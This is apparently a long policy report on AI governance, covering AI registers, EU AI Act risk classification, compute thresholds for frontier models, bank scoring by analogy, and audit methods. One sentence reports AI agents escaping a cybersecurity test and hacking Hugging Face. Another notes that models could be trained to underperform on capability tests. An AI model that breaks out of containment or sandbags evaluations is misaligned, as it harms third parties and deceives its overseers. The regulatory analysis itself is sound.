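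The EU planned a more ambitious database, EUDAMED, with six modules covering companies, devices, certificates, clinical studies, incidents and market surveillance. It was due in 2020. The law made its use compulsory only once an independent audit had found all six modules working, so delays to the clinical studies module held up the other five. In 2024 the EU changed the law to let modules start separately. Four became compulsory on 28 May 2026, but the modules for clinical studies and incidents did not. Manufacturers had until 28 November to enter devices already on sale. The Commission could avoid some of these delays with its AI database by opening the simplest part first.

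### Mortgage lenders: a register tied to a licence

US state regulators launched a shared licensing database, now called the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, in January 2008. Before that, a loan officer who lost a licence in one state could apply in another where officials might not know about the loss. Later in 2008, Congress made registration compulsory for loan officers. Each officer has a number that stays the same across states and employers and appears on borrowers' loan documents. The public can look up the number to see whether the officer is licensed and whether regulators have taken action against them.

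Officials use this database because applications and yearly renewals go through it. A lender who neglects an entry therefore risks losing the right to lend.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using the financial regulators' platform as a secure channel for states to share confidential safety reports on frontier models. Narayan is concerned about models that developers run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running mostly on an unreleased model got out of a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A register of products on sale would not have listed that model.

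New York is well placed to try this because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already licenses lenders through the system. Other states may find it harder, because Congress wrote the system's confidentiality rules for officials who oversee mortgages and other financial services. In California, for example, reports of AI safety incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services.

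### Why some registers get used

A legal requirement gets entries into a register but doesn't guarantee their quality. US agencies have to compile their AI inventory, yet they left almost half of it blank. A lender has a stronger reason to complete the form, because an official will read it before deciding on its licence. Most AI registers are meant for the general public and have no such reader.

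Mistakes also last longer when nobody reads the entries. An official who has to act on an entry will probably notice if it makes no sense. If nobody has to act on it, someone else must check it, as the Dutch auditors are now supposed to do.

Das and Guha had no common identifier to tell them whether two registers described the same system, so they compared names, organisations and descriptions, then reviewed 490 possible pairs by hand and confirmed 81. With a shared number, a computer could have matched the entries in seconds. A regulator could also require an AI system's register number on the letter that tells a job applicant or benefits claimant the outcome, so that the person could find the entry.

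Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. Lenders and device manufacturers had also dealt with regulators for decades before the databases existed, which must have helped.

Defenders of thin registers can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that an inspector doesn't need full details from the register, because she can demand the documents once she knows that a system exists and who runs it. For this purpose, short entries for every system are more useful than long entries for a few. The entry for the Dutch welfare tool omitted its worst hazards but mentioned two impact assessments that an ombudsman could ask to see.

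A register is an unreliable guide for inspectors where systems are missing or wrongly labelled. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. An inspector with 1,507 entries and time to examine twenty would probably start with those marked high-risk, and might never reach the others.

Even a thin register, though, would be an improvement for software that ranks job applicants. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote in February 2026 that the public had only a limited overview of which AI systems were available for recruitment and which organisations used them.

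## Sorting AI systems into risk tiers by their use

An inspector who starts with the register's high-risk entries relies on systems having been classified correctly. In the EU, classification is mostly the provider's job. The provider answers a series of legal questions, and most of the answers depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The same software can therefore fall into different tiers if companies sell it for different uses. General-purpose models follow separate rules based on capability and computing power.

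### Is it AI, and does the Act ban it?

The AI Act applies only to software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. ShortRank, the invented ranking software from the sample register entries, does this when it scores a CV. A spreadsheet that rejects everyone without a degree because a manager typed in that rule generally falls outside the Act, even if it rejects the same people. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that the Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and systems built solely for scientific research.

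The provider then checks the list of banned practices. The original eight include certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases. The July 2026 amendment added two more, which cover AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

The ban closest to hiring covers AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. ShortRank reads CVs, so this ban does not affect it. A version that judged applicants' enthusiasm from their faces in video interviews would probably be illegal, but one that used the wording of their cover letters probably would not, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification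 of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count faces, voices and the way someone types as biometric, but not the content of the text.

### Products that already need outside testing

A lawful system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I of the Act lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is itself one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside organisation to check the product before sale. The scan reader is itself a medical device, so its provider doesn't need to work out whether it is a safety component.

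AI built into another product can be high-risk if it is a safety component, meaning that its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or that its failure would endanger them. The European Parliament and Council tightened this definition in July because they thought the old wording might make too many systems high-risk. The new text excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar purposes unrelated to safety. A product also no longer meets the testing condition if it needs outside testing only because it might cause radio interference.

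The definition covers more than it appears to, because AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. The European Commission gives the example of AI that tunes a household gas appliance to burn fuel efficiently, which is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that schedules heating around a family's habits is not, since a fault would only leave them cold or raise their bill.

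The amendment made a bigger change for machinery. AI in a factory robot can still be high-risk, but most of the detailed requirements for its manufacturer will be in machinery law. The Commission has until August 2028 to add rules there that give similar protection.

### The eight areas of Annex III

ShortRank is not a regulated product, so its provider moves on to Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas.

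| Area | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by their faces |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the supply of water or electricity |
| Education | Deciding who is admitted to a university |
| Employment | Filtering job applications |
| Essential services | Assessing a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
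| Migration, asylum and borders | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges; influencing how people vote |

A system has to serve one of the specific uses on the list, not just work in one of the areas. For example, software that scores the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk, but software that scores only companies is not.

A system's risk tier can also depend on who uses it. Under the European Commission's draft, a program that ranks candidates or vacancies for caseworkers at an employment agency is high-risk. A program that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies for herself is not on the high-risk list, as long as only she sees the results, even though the two programs might do much the same calculation.

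ShortRank belongs on the list because Annex III covers filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Its provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by leaving the final choice to a recruiter, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system with a listed use as not high-risk if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below come from the European Commission.

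| Condition | Could qualify | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checks a lawyer's accreditation against an official list | Labels case documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improves finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Compares completed benefit checks for quality control | Proposes new outcomes from criteria it found in old decisions |
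| Prepares for an assessment | Finds the legal provisions an official may need | Recommends an outcome for the case |

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about them, such as how well they will work. ShortRank does this. It would probably also fail the test for a narrow procedural task, because the Commission says that a system that scores or ranks its input is unlikely to pass. If the provider registers it as a document organiser but promises recruiters the "top five candidates" on its website, the website counts as evidence of the intended purpose.

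The profiling rule can also apply to tools that don't assess applicants. The Commission describes software that checks whether recruiters' decisions deviate from company policy. This software might qualify for the exception for detecting patterns, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because it is then profiling them.

Small differences in function can separate exempt systems from high-risk ones. A system that extracts information from CVs and stores it in a database for recruiters to search can be exempt. A system that takes a recruiter's criteria, searches CV databases and online profiles, and returns a shortlist is high-risk. Many products probably fall in between, such as a search box that puts the closest matches at the top. The provider may see this as plain search, but it works like a ranking for applicants who appear many pages down.

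A provider can't lower ShortRank's risk tier by splitting the system into small modules that each look harmless. The Commission treats the modules as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies the same rule to AI agents that pass work to one another.

### What each tier requires, and from when

| Tier | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | No sale or use | 2 February 2025 for the original eight |
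| High-risk: Annex III uses | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk: regulated products | Broadly the same, combined with the checks under product law | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Transparency duties only | Telling people that they are talking to an AI system; labelling deepfakes; marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on sale |
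| Everything else | No duties specific to the system | – |

The transparency duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones. If ShortRank interviewed applicants through a chatbot, it would have to meet both. In every tier, companies must take steps to help their staff understand AI, although the July amendment made clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Providers of high-risk systems have many more duties, starting with looking for risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reducing them by design where they can. Their training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess. They must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The Act does not set those thresholds, so ShortRank's provider has to decide, at least initially, how large a difference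 between men's and women's scores is acceptable.

The European Parliament and Council delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that providers need were late, and many of the national authorities that would supervise providers were late being set up. They argued that keeping the original dates would have raised costs without good reason. The Act also required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not release a draft until 19 May.

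The delay may have a lasting effect, because products on sale before the Act's cut-off date can remain exempt from the high-risk rules as long as their design does not change significantly. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same model. Software that changes every few months will probably lose this exemption sooner than a lift controller that stays the same for a decade. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

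### How medical regulators classify devices

US law has sorted medical devices into three classes since 1976. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only general controls, which include registration, proper labelling and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, also need special controls written for that type of device, such as particular tests. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need full FDA approval because these controls are not enough to provide reasonable assurance of their safety and effectiveness.

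The US classes therefore depend on what it takes to make a device safe for its intended use and on how much harm it could do. A device can move down a class once regulators know how to control its risks. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms started in class III. In January 2020 the FDA moved it to class II, along with similar software for finding lung nodules and tooth decay, because it had concluded that special controls would be enough to manage the risks. These controls include testing whether the software helps doctors find more disease. Annex III has no such mechanism for an individual product, so ShortRank would stay high-risk even if its provider proved it was fairer than any human recruiter.

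American manufacturers also have less classifying to do. The FDA has classified about 1,700 types of device, and a manufacturer looks for the type that matches its product. A new device that matches none of them is in class III until the FDA decides otherwise. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a use outside regulated products has no high-risk duties unless it is on the list.

Under EU medical device law's rule for software, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in class I, where manufacturers can usually certify their own products.

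An outside testing organisation must check software in class IIa or above, and this requirement also makes AI software high-risk under the AI Act. The scan reader is at least in class IIa, and a missed tumour could justify a higher class. As the European Commission explains, the AI Act relies on the medical device classification. A manufacturer that wrongly puts its AI software in class I therefore avoids both the outside check and the high-risk tier, at least until an authority notices.

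### How often the answer is unclear

In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies used in areas such as marketing, production and personnel. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) reports that 18 per cent were high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk. The other 40 per cent were unclear, and these were concentrated in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent.

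A month later, *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) reported on German projects listed by the Plattform Lernende Systeme, one of the two platforms that Peljto and colleagues later audited. Experts in law and computer science applied the Commission's 2021 draft to the systems and concluded that it would regulate about 30 per cent of them. They too found that it was often unclear whether a provision applied.

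These figures are now mainly of historical interest because both studies used drafts of the law, and appliedAI's classifications did not take the Article 6(3) exception into account. The appliedAI systems later became the first batch in the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which contains 641 systems. The Institute warns that most of them come from industry and that the data leans towards Germany. It also says that some classifications were unclear because the system descriptions lacked detail, so better drafting of the law could not have settled every case.

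Neither study measured how often providers choose the wrong tier. That would have required correct classifications to compare with, and no authority had yet ruled on any of the systems. Researchers could now have several lawyers separately classify the same product descriptions under the final Act and count how often they disagree. Frequent disagreement would suggest that self-classification is unreliable, though it would not show which lawyers were right.

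The European Commission's draft guidelines should make many of the employment cases easier to classify, because they explain how more than a dozen recruitment tools would be classified. Comments on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

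### Providers judge their own products

A provider saves money by concluding that its product is not high-risk. The Netherlands Court of Audit found a similar incentive among public bodies classifying their own systems. The Act limits self-serving classifications by fixing the four conditions for exemption and excluding systems that profile people. The European Commission also wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly and to record the system's purpose, why its use is on the high-risk list, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile people.

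Market surveillance authorities can ask for that record, examine the system and order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those requirements. These powers should deter blatant misclassification, such as selling ShortRank as a filing tool. They will be less effective where the provider has an arguable case for its classification and nobody complains, since the shortened register entry gives an authority little reason to pick out that product.

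Customers may be better placed to notice a wrongly claimed exemption. The Commission encourages deployers to look up a product's claimed exemption before they buy it. An employer who had watched a demonstration of ShortRank's rankings would know at once that "narrow procedural task" was wrong, but might have little reason to report a product they wanted to use.

### Tools with no single use

Suppose Northlight, the fictional frontier developer, sells a chatbot as an assistant for any office task. Its sales material never mentions hiring, but a recruiter can still paste in fifty CVs and ask for the best five.

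The European Commission proposes to treat such a chatbot as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote them. Taken literally, this would make many general chatbots high-risk. Their providers would have to either meet the requirements for every listed use they had not excluded or clearly exclude those uses in everything they publish.

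Most providers will presumably rule out high-risk uses, which shifts the problem to their customers. A company that turns a general tool into a high-risk system by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's duties. The recruiter's employer could therefore become responsible for documenting a system whose training data it has never seen. The original provider would normally have to supply information and documents. But the Act releases it from this duty if it clearly ruled out high-risk use, and a small firm could hardly comply without that help.

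The rule still makes some sense as a warning to employers to use software designed for hiring, whose provider has done the required work. But it can only influence employers who know about it.

### A list in place of a measurement

The Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but nobody has to estimate either to put ShortRank in the high-risk tier. Software that ranks ten applicants for a café job is in the same tier as software that ranks a million people a year. The European Commission confirms that the exception also requires no separate assessment of how dangerous a system is. A system qualifies for it by meeting one of the four conditions.

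Fry draws on Julia Black's work to argue that some AI technologies create deep uncertainty, in which nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. Calling this "risk" suggests a precision that does not exist. Fry also argues that deciding which risks count requires judging whose interests matter, and that marginalised groups tend to lose out.

This is a good objection to presenting the tiers as the result of a calculation, but a weaker one to having a list at all. Legislators can decide that people deserve protection when software affects their chances of getting a job, even if nobody knows how often such software discriminates. A provider can also check a list much more easily than it can estimate the probability of discrimination, and an official can check the provider's answer. The drawback is that some harmless systems will face heavy duties and some harmful ones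 will face none.

Under the Act, the Commission must review the list every year and can add a use if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Osborne Clarke's text sets out eleven criteria, including how widely people use such systems, whether they have already caused harm, whether the people affected can opt out, and how easily someone can reverse the result. The Commission can also remove uses that no longer pose significant risks, and add, change or delete conditions in the exception.

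However, it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and adding a ninth area would take a new law. An AI companion for lonely teenagers falls under none of the eight unless it also does something listed, such as reading emotions from their voices.

Evidence for adding uses to the high-risk list may also arrive slowly. The Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems, so most official reports will concern uses already on the list. For other uses, the Commission will depend on complaints, journalists and researchers. The FDA took about two decades to move mammogram software down a class, even though it had clinical data on them from the start.

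## Thresholds for general-purpose models and their developers

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so its provider cannot answer most of the questions that put ShortRank in the high-risk tier. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York instead consider how much computation the developer used to train the model. California and New York also consider the developer's revenue.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the amount of computation used to train a model is the best available measure for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and outsiders can in principle check the amount used. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

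### The tests in force

The EU has two tiers for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold for the lower tier at about 10²³ training operations (a one followed by 23 zeros) for models that generate language, images or video. The figure is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if training it took ten times as much computation. Providers in the lower tier must generally document their models, and all of them need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

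The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

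Providers have to work out the figure before the main training run starts, and notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold. They can use actual or forecast test results to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but their duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not help their case, because the Commission treats a model with good safeguards as still posing the risk.

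The law sets a fixed compute threshold, but which models count as "most advanced" changes as newer models are released. A provider whose model was trained in late 2026 with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations should therefore have a good case for leaving the tier, though it still has to make that case and officials have to respond to it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the model's size, its training data, the computation used to train it and how many people use it. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

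A model that matches the best in the world belongs in the upper tier however little computation it took, but a provider must notify the Commission only if its model reaches the computation threshold or is a large modification of a model already in the tier. The Commission would have to discover an unusually efficient model by itself.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must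 publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In New York, it must also file the disclosure statement.

A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has no product to sell yet would stay in the group with lighter requirements. Unlike the Commission, New York's office cannot add a model that falls below the threshold, but from 2028 its annual report can recommend changes to the law.

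### Working out the number

For most large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × word-pieces

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and word-pieces (or tokens) are the words and fragments of words it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word-piece. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

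A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion word-pieces, therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. To stay under the EU threshold, the developer would have had to stop training at about 4.2 trillion word-pieces. The research group Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model of almost the same size.

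The other method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. For example, 16,000 chips, each with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and running at 40 per cent of it, would take about 66 days to train the same model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, recommends that providers report both estimates, because a large mismatch would suggest a mistake or a false figure.

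The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold.

### What the number misses

Training a model of a given ability takes less and less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, learned from 14.8 trillion word-pieces and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each one. With 37 billion as the parameter count, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took more than ten times as many operations to train.

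Many newer models also get better results by doing more computation before they answer a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds and finds that none imposes any duty based on this computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of the training and answering computation. This would track ability better, but the amount of computation used for an answer depends on the question and on what the customer will pay. A provider couldn't give one figure before release unless the law specified which setting to assume.

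It is harder to justify leaving out distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose a competitor trains a model of 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion word-pieces, one trillion of them written by Northlight's NL-5, which has 2 trillion parameters. Training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the EU guidelines, the total also includes the computation used to produce training text that isn't public, which adds about 4 × 10²⁴, but not the 4 × 10²⁶ operations that went into NL-5. The total is therefore 5.8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold even if the small model can do much of what NL-5 can. The position is less clear if Northlight makes the small model itself, because the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the original.

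Fine-tuning by an outside company rarely counts either. Under the guidelines, the company normally becomes the provider of the changed model only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the model with 400 billion parameters, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or training on five trillion word-pieces. Someone who fine-tuned it on ten million word-pieces, perhaps to stop it refusing dangerous requests, would use less than a millionth of the original computation. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

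This rule protects thousands of small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes, and a much lower threshold would burden them all. But the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how the modification changes it. Erben and colleagues make a similar point about developers' own fine-tuning, which can greatly improve a specific skill with a modest amount of computation.

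All of these figures come from the companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical way to check them. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates computation from test scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to identify a very large model, but not to catch a company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations after using twice that many. Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that perform suspiciously well for their reported computation and protecting employees who expose false figures.

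### How many models and companies the tests catch

| Test | Models | Companies | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU lower tier (about 10²³) | About 59 that owed a public data summary | No count | August 2026 |
| EU upper tier (10²⁵) | 33, and 22 more that might qualify | 12 | Mid-2025 |
| California and New York (10²⁶) | At least 2 | At least 2 | Mid-2025 |

The first row comes from *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by AIAL, a research group in Dublin. AIAL found 39 summaries of training data and judged that another 20 models should have had one. These figures undercount the models in the tier because they leave out older models whose providers have until August 2027 to comply.

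The other rows are based on Epoch AI's list. The two models with estimates above 10²⁶ were xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI had no estimate for eight of the 33 models, including some of the strongest from OpenAI and Google.

These counts are now well out of date. The first model above 10²⁵, GPT-4, came out in March 2023, and Grok-3 passed 10²⁶ about two years later. Epoch AI's list had 21 models by the end of 2024. If other developers also take two years to increase training compute tenfold, about twenty models would be above the American threshold by the end of 2026. Probably fewer than a dozen companies also pass the revenue test, and New York's public list of filers should soon allow a firmer count.

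The number of models in the EU's upper tier will grow much faster than officials can examine them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have also pushed for an increase, to ease the burden on their own companies.

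The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the technology. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to a change by April, and the consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

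Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold should fall, because developers can reach that ability with less computation each year. It should rise if the aim is to examine the newest and most capable models. The Act defines the tier by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold, but a model that can help with a cyberattack can still do harm after a rival trains a better one.

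### How regulators score the largest banks

Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem since the 2008 financial crisis. They wanted to identify banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and no single measure was enough. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, therefore scores banks in five equally weighted categories, each made up of one or more indicators. It divides a bank's figure for each indicator by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, then averages the results within each category.

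The table works this out for an invented bank.

| Category | What it covers | Share of sample total | Share after year-end cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Substitutability | Services that are hard to replace, such as payments | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value | 2.5% | 2.1% |
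| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| **Average** | | **2.36%** | **2.28%** |

Regulators write the average in hundredths of a percentage point, so this bank scores 236. A score of 130 makes a bank globally important, and the extra capital it must hold rises by bucket:

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
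| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

The hypothetical bank is in the second bucket. If it closes enough derivatives contracts in December to lower its complexity share to 2.1 per cent, its score drops to 228 and it moves to the first bucket. Because it has risk-weighted assets of €1 trillion, the move lowers its capital requirement by €5 billion, and it can take out similar contracts again in January.

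Banks do this. Economists at the European Central Bank found in 2019 that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at the end of the year, and that those with more to gain cut more. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing most year-end figures with averages over the year.

A developer could use the same trick with revenue or monthly users, by delaying a contract or limiting sign-ups for a few weeks. It can't do this with training computation, because it can't undo a training run, but it can plan a run that stops just short of a fixed computation threshold.

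Relative scores also keep the list of banks short, since it doesn't lengthen just because every bank grows. It had 29 banks in November 2025. Erben and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2025 that would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and it would have covered six of the 25 models for which Epoch AI had a figure. The disadvantage is that one company's huge training run could raise the threshold and suddenly release its competitors from their duties.

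The buckets may be the more useful idea to borrow, because a bank's burden rises in steps, whereas an AI developer just over the EU threshold has the same basic duties as one that used fifty times as much computation. But a score with five categories requires reliable figures for all five. Unlike banks, AI developers mostly do not report such figures to regulators.

### Testing capabilities, counting users or measuring the company

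Cohere, which develops language models, argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more training computation doesn't necessarily mean more risk. Cohere has an interest in lighter rules, but DeepSeek's results support at least part of its argument. Instead of relying on training computation, regulators could test what a model can do. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission, proposes combining a model's scores on many benchmarks into one measure of general ability and using it to identify the most advanced models. Another, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes adding tests for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

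Such tests could catch an efficient model that the computation threshold misses. However, they can only be run once a model exists, and benchmarks lose their value once most models score near the top. A developer might also train its model to do badly on a test if a high score would bring extra duties. A regulator would therefore do better to use computation to decide which developers to watch before training, then use test results to decide how strict to be.

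Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, argue for counting users. A chatbot with a slight political bias does little harm in one conversation but could shift public opinion if millions of people consult it, even if other models are far more capable. They propose that companies offering access to models report each month how many people in the EU used each model more than a set number of times. Only models with millions of users would meet this criterion.

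The user count would be rough. When a business builds a chatbot on someone else's model, the model's host sees one customer, even if a million people use the chatbot, so the business would have to report too. Röttger and colleagues expect hundreds of companies to fall under the reporting duty, but cannot say how many models would qualify, because so little usage data is public. They also accept that wide use alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A user count would miss a dangerous model with few users, so it would have to supplement the computation threshold rather than replace it.

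Other proposals apply the threshold to the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, favoured regulating the developers that spend the most on AI research. A spending threshold would cover the well-funded start-up that New York's revenue test treats lightly, and a company's duties could extend to models it uses only internally. But the competitor that distilled NL-5 might spend very little, and neither its budget nor its training computation would bring it to a regulator's attention.

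## How an AI system is audited

Risk tiers and thresholds determine which requirements apply to a company, and an audit checks whether the company meets them. AI auditors have few detailed standards to follow, unlike accountants who audit a company's books. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) observe in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that people often mean different things by "AI audit".

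### Processes, behaviour and effects

An auditor can examine how an organisation works, how its AI system behaves, or how the system's use affects people. A process audit of ShortRank, which might not involve running the software, would check whether its provider, Tallwood, tests each new version, who reads the results, and whether that person can stop a release.

To audit ShortRank's behaviour, an auditor would give it CVs and compare the scores, for example for the same CV under a man's name and a woman's. To audit its effects, the auditor would have to find out which applicants got interviews and jobs, though those outcomes also depend on how recruiters use the ranking. An auditor of the scan reader could likewise examine how the manufacturer handles hospitals' complaints, count the tumours the device finds in stored scans, or compare how many cancers doctors find with and without it.

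A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A company with careful procedures can still sell a biased product, and an unbiased ranking does little for women if recruiters still pass over female candidates.

### From scope to follow-up

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure modelled on financial audits. They all have ties to BABL AI, which audits hiring software, and have used the procedure on real clients.

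The auditor first sets the scope: which version of ShortRank to audit, for which jobs, and against which law or standard. The auditor then turns that law or standard into criteria, which are conditions precise enough to decide from evidence whether the company meets them. For example, the auditor could replace "The software must be fair", which is too vague, with the criterion that Tallwood has calculated the share of each group that reaches the shortlist and can justify counting a place on the shortlist, rather than a job offer, as success.

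Lam and colleagues drew up fourteen audit criteria for New York City's law on hiring software. Eight concern the statistics, which are all the law explicitly requires. The other six concern the company. For example, it must have assessed the risks of bias and have someone responsible for them with enough influence to change the product.

Tallwood then submits documents to show that it meets each criterion. The auditor reads them, asks for more where they lack detail, and interviews staff. Since documents can contain errors or lies, the auditor also has to verify them, perhaps by reading internal messages or watching an engineer repeat a calculation.

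Interviews can change what the auditor measures. Lam and colleagues give the example of software that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. An auditor who learns this should check that the statistics account for it, for instance by counting how many women appear on the first page.

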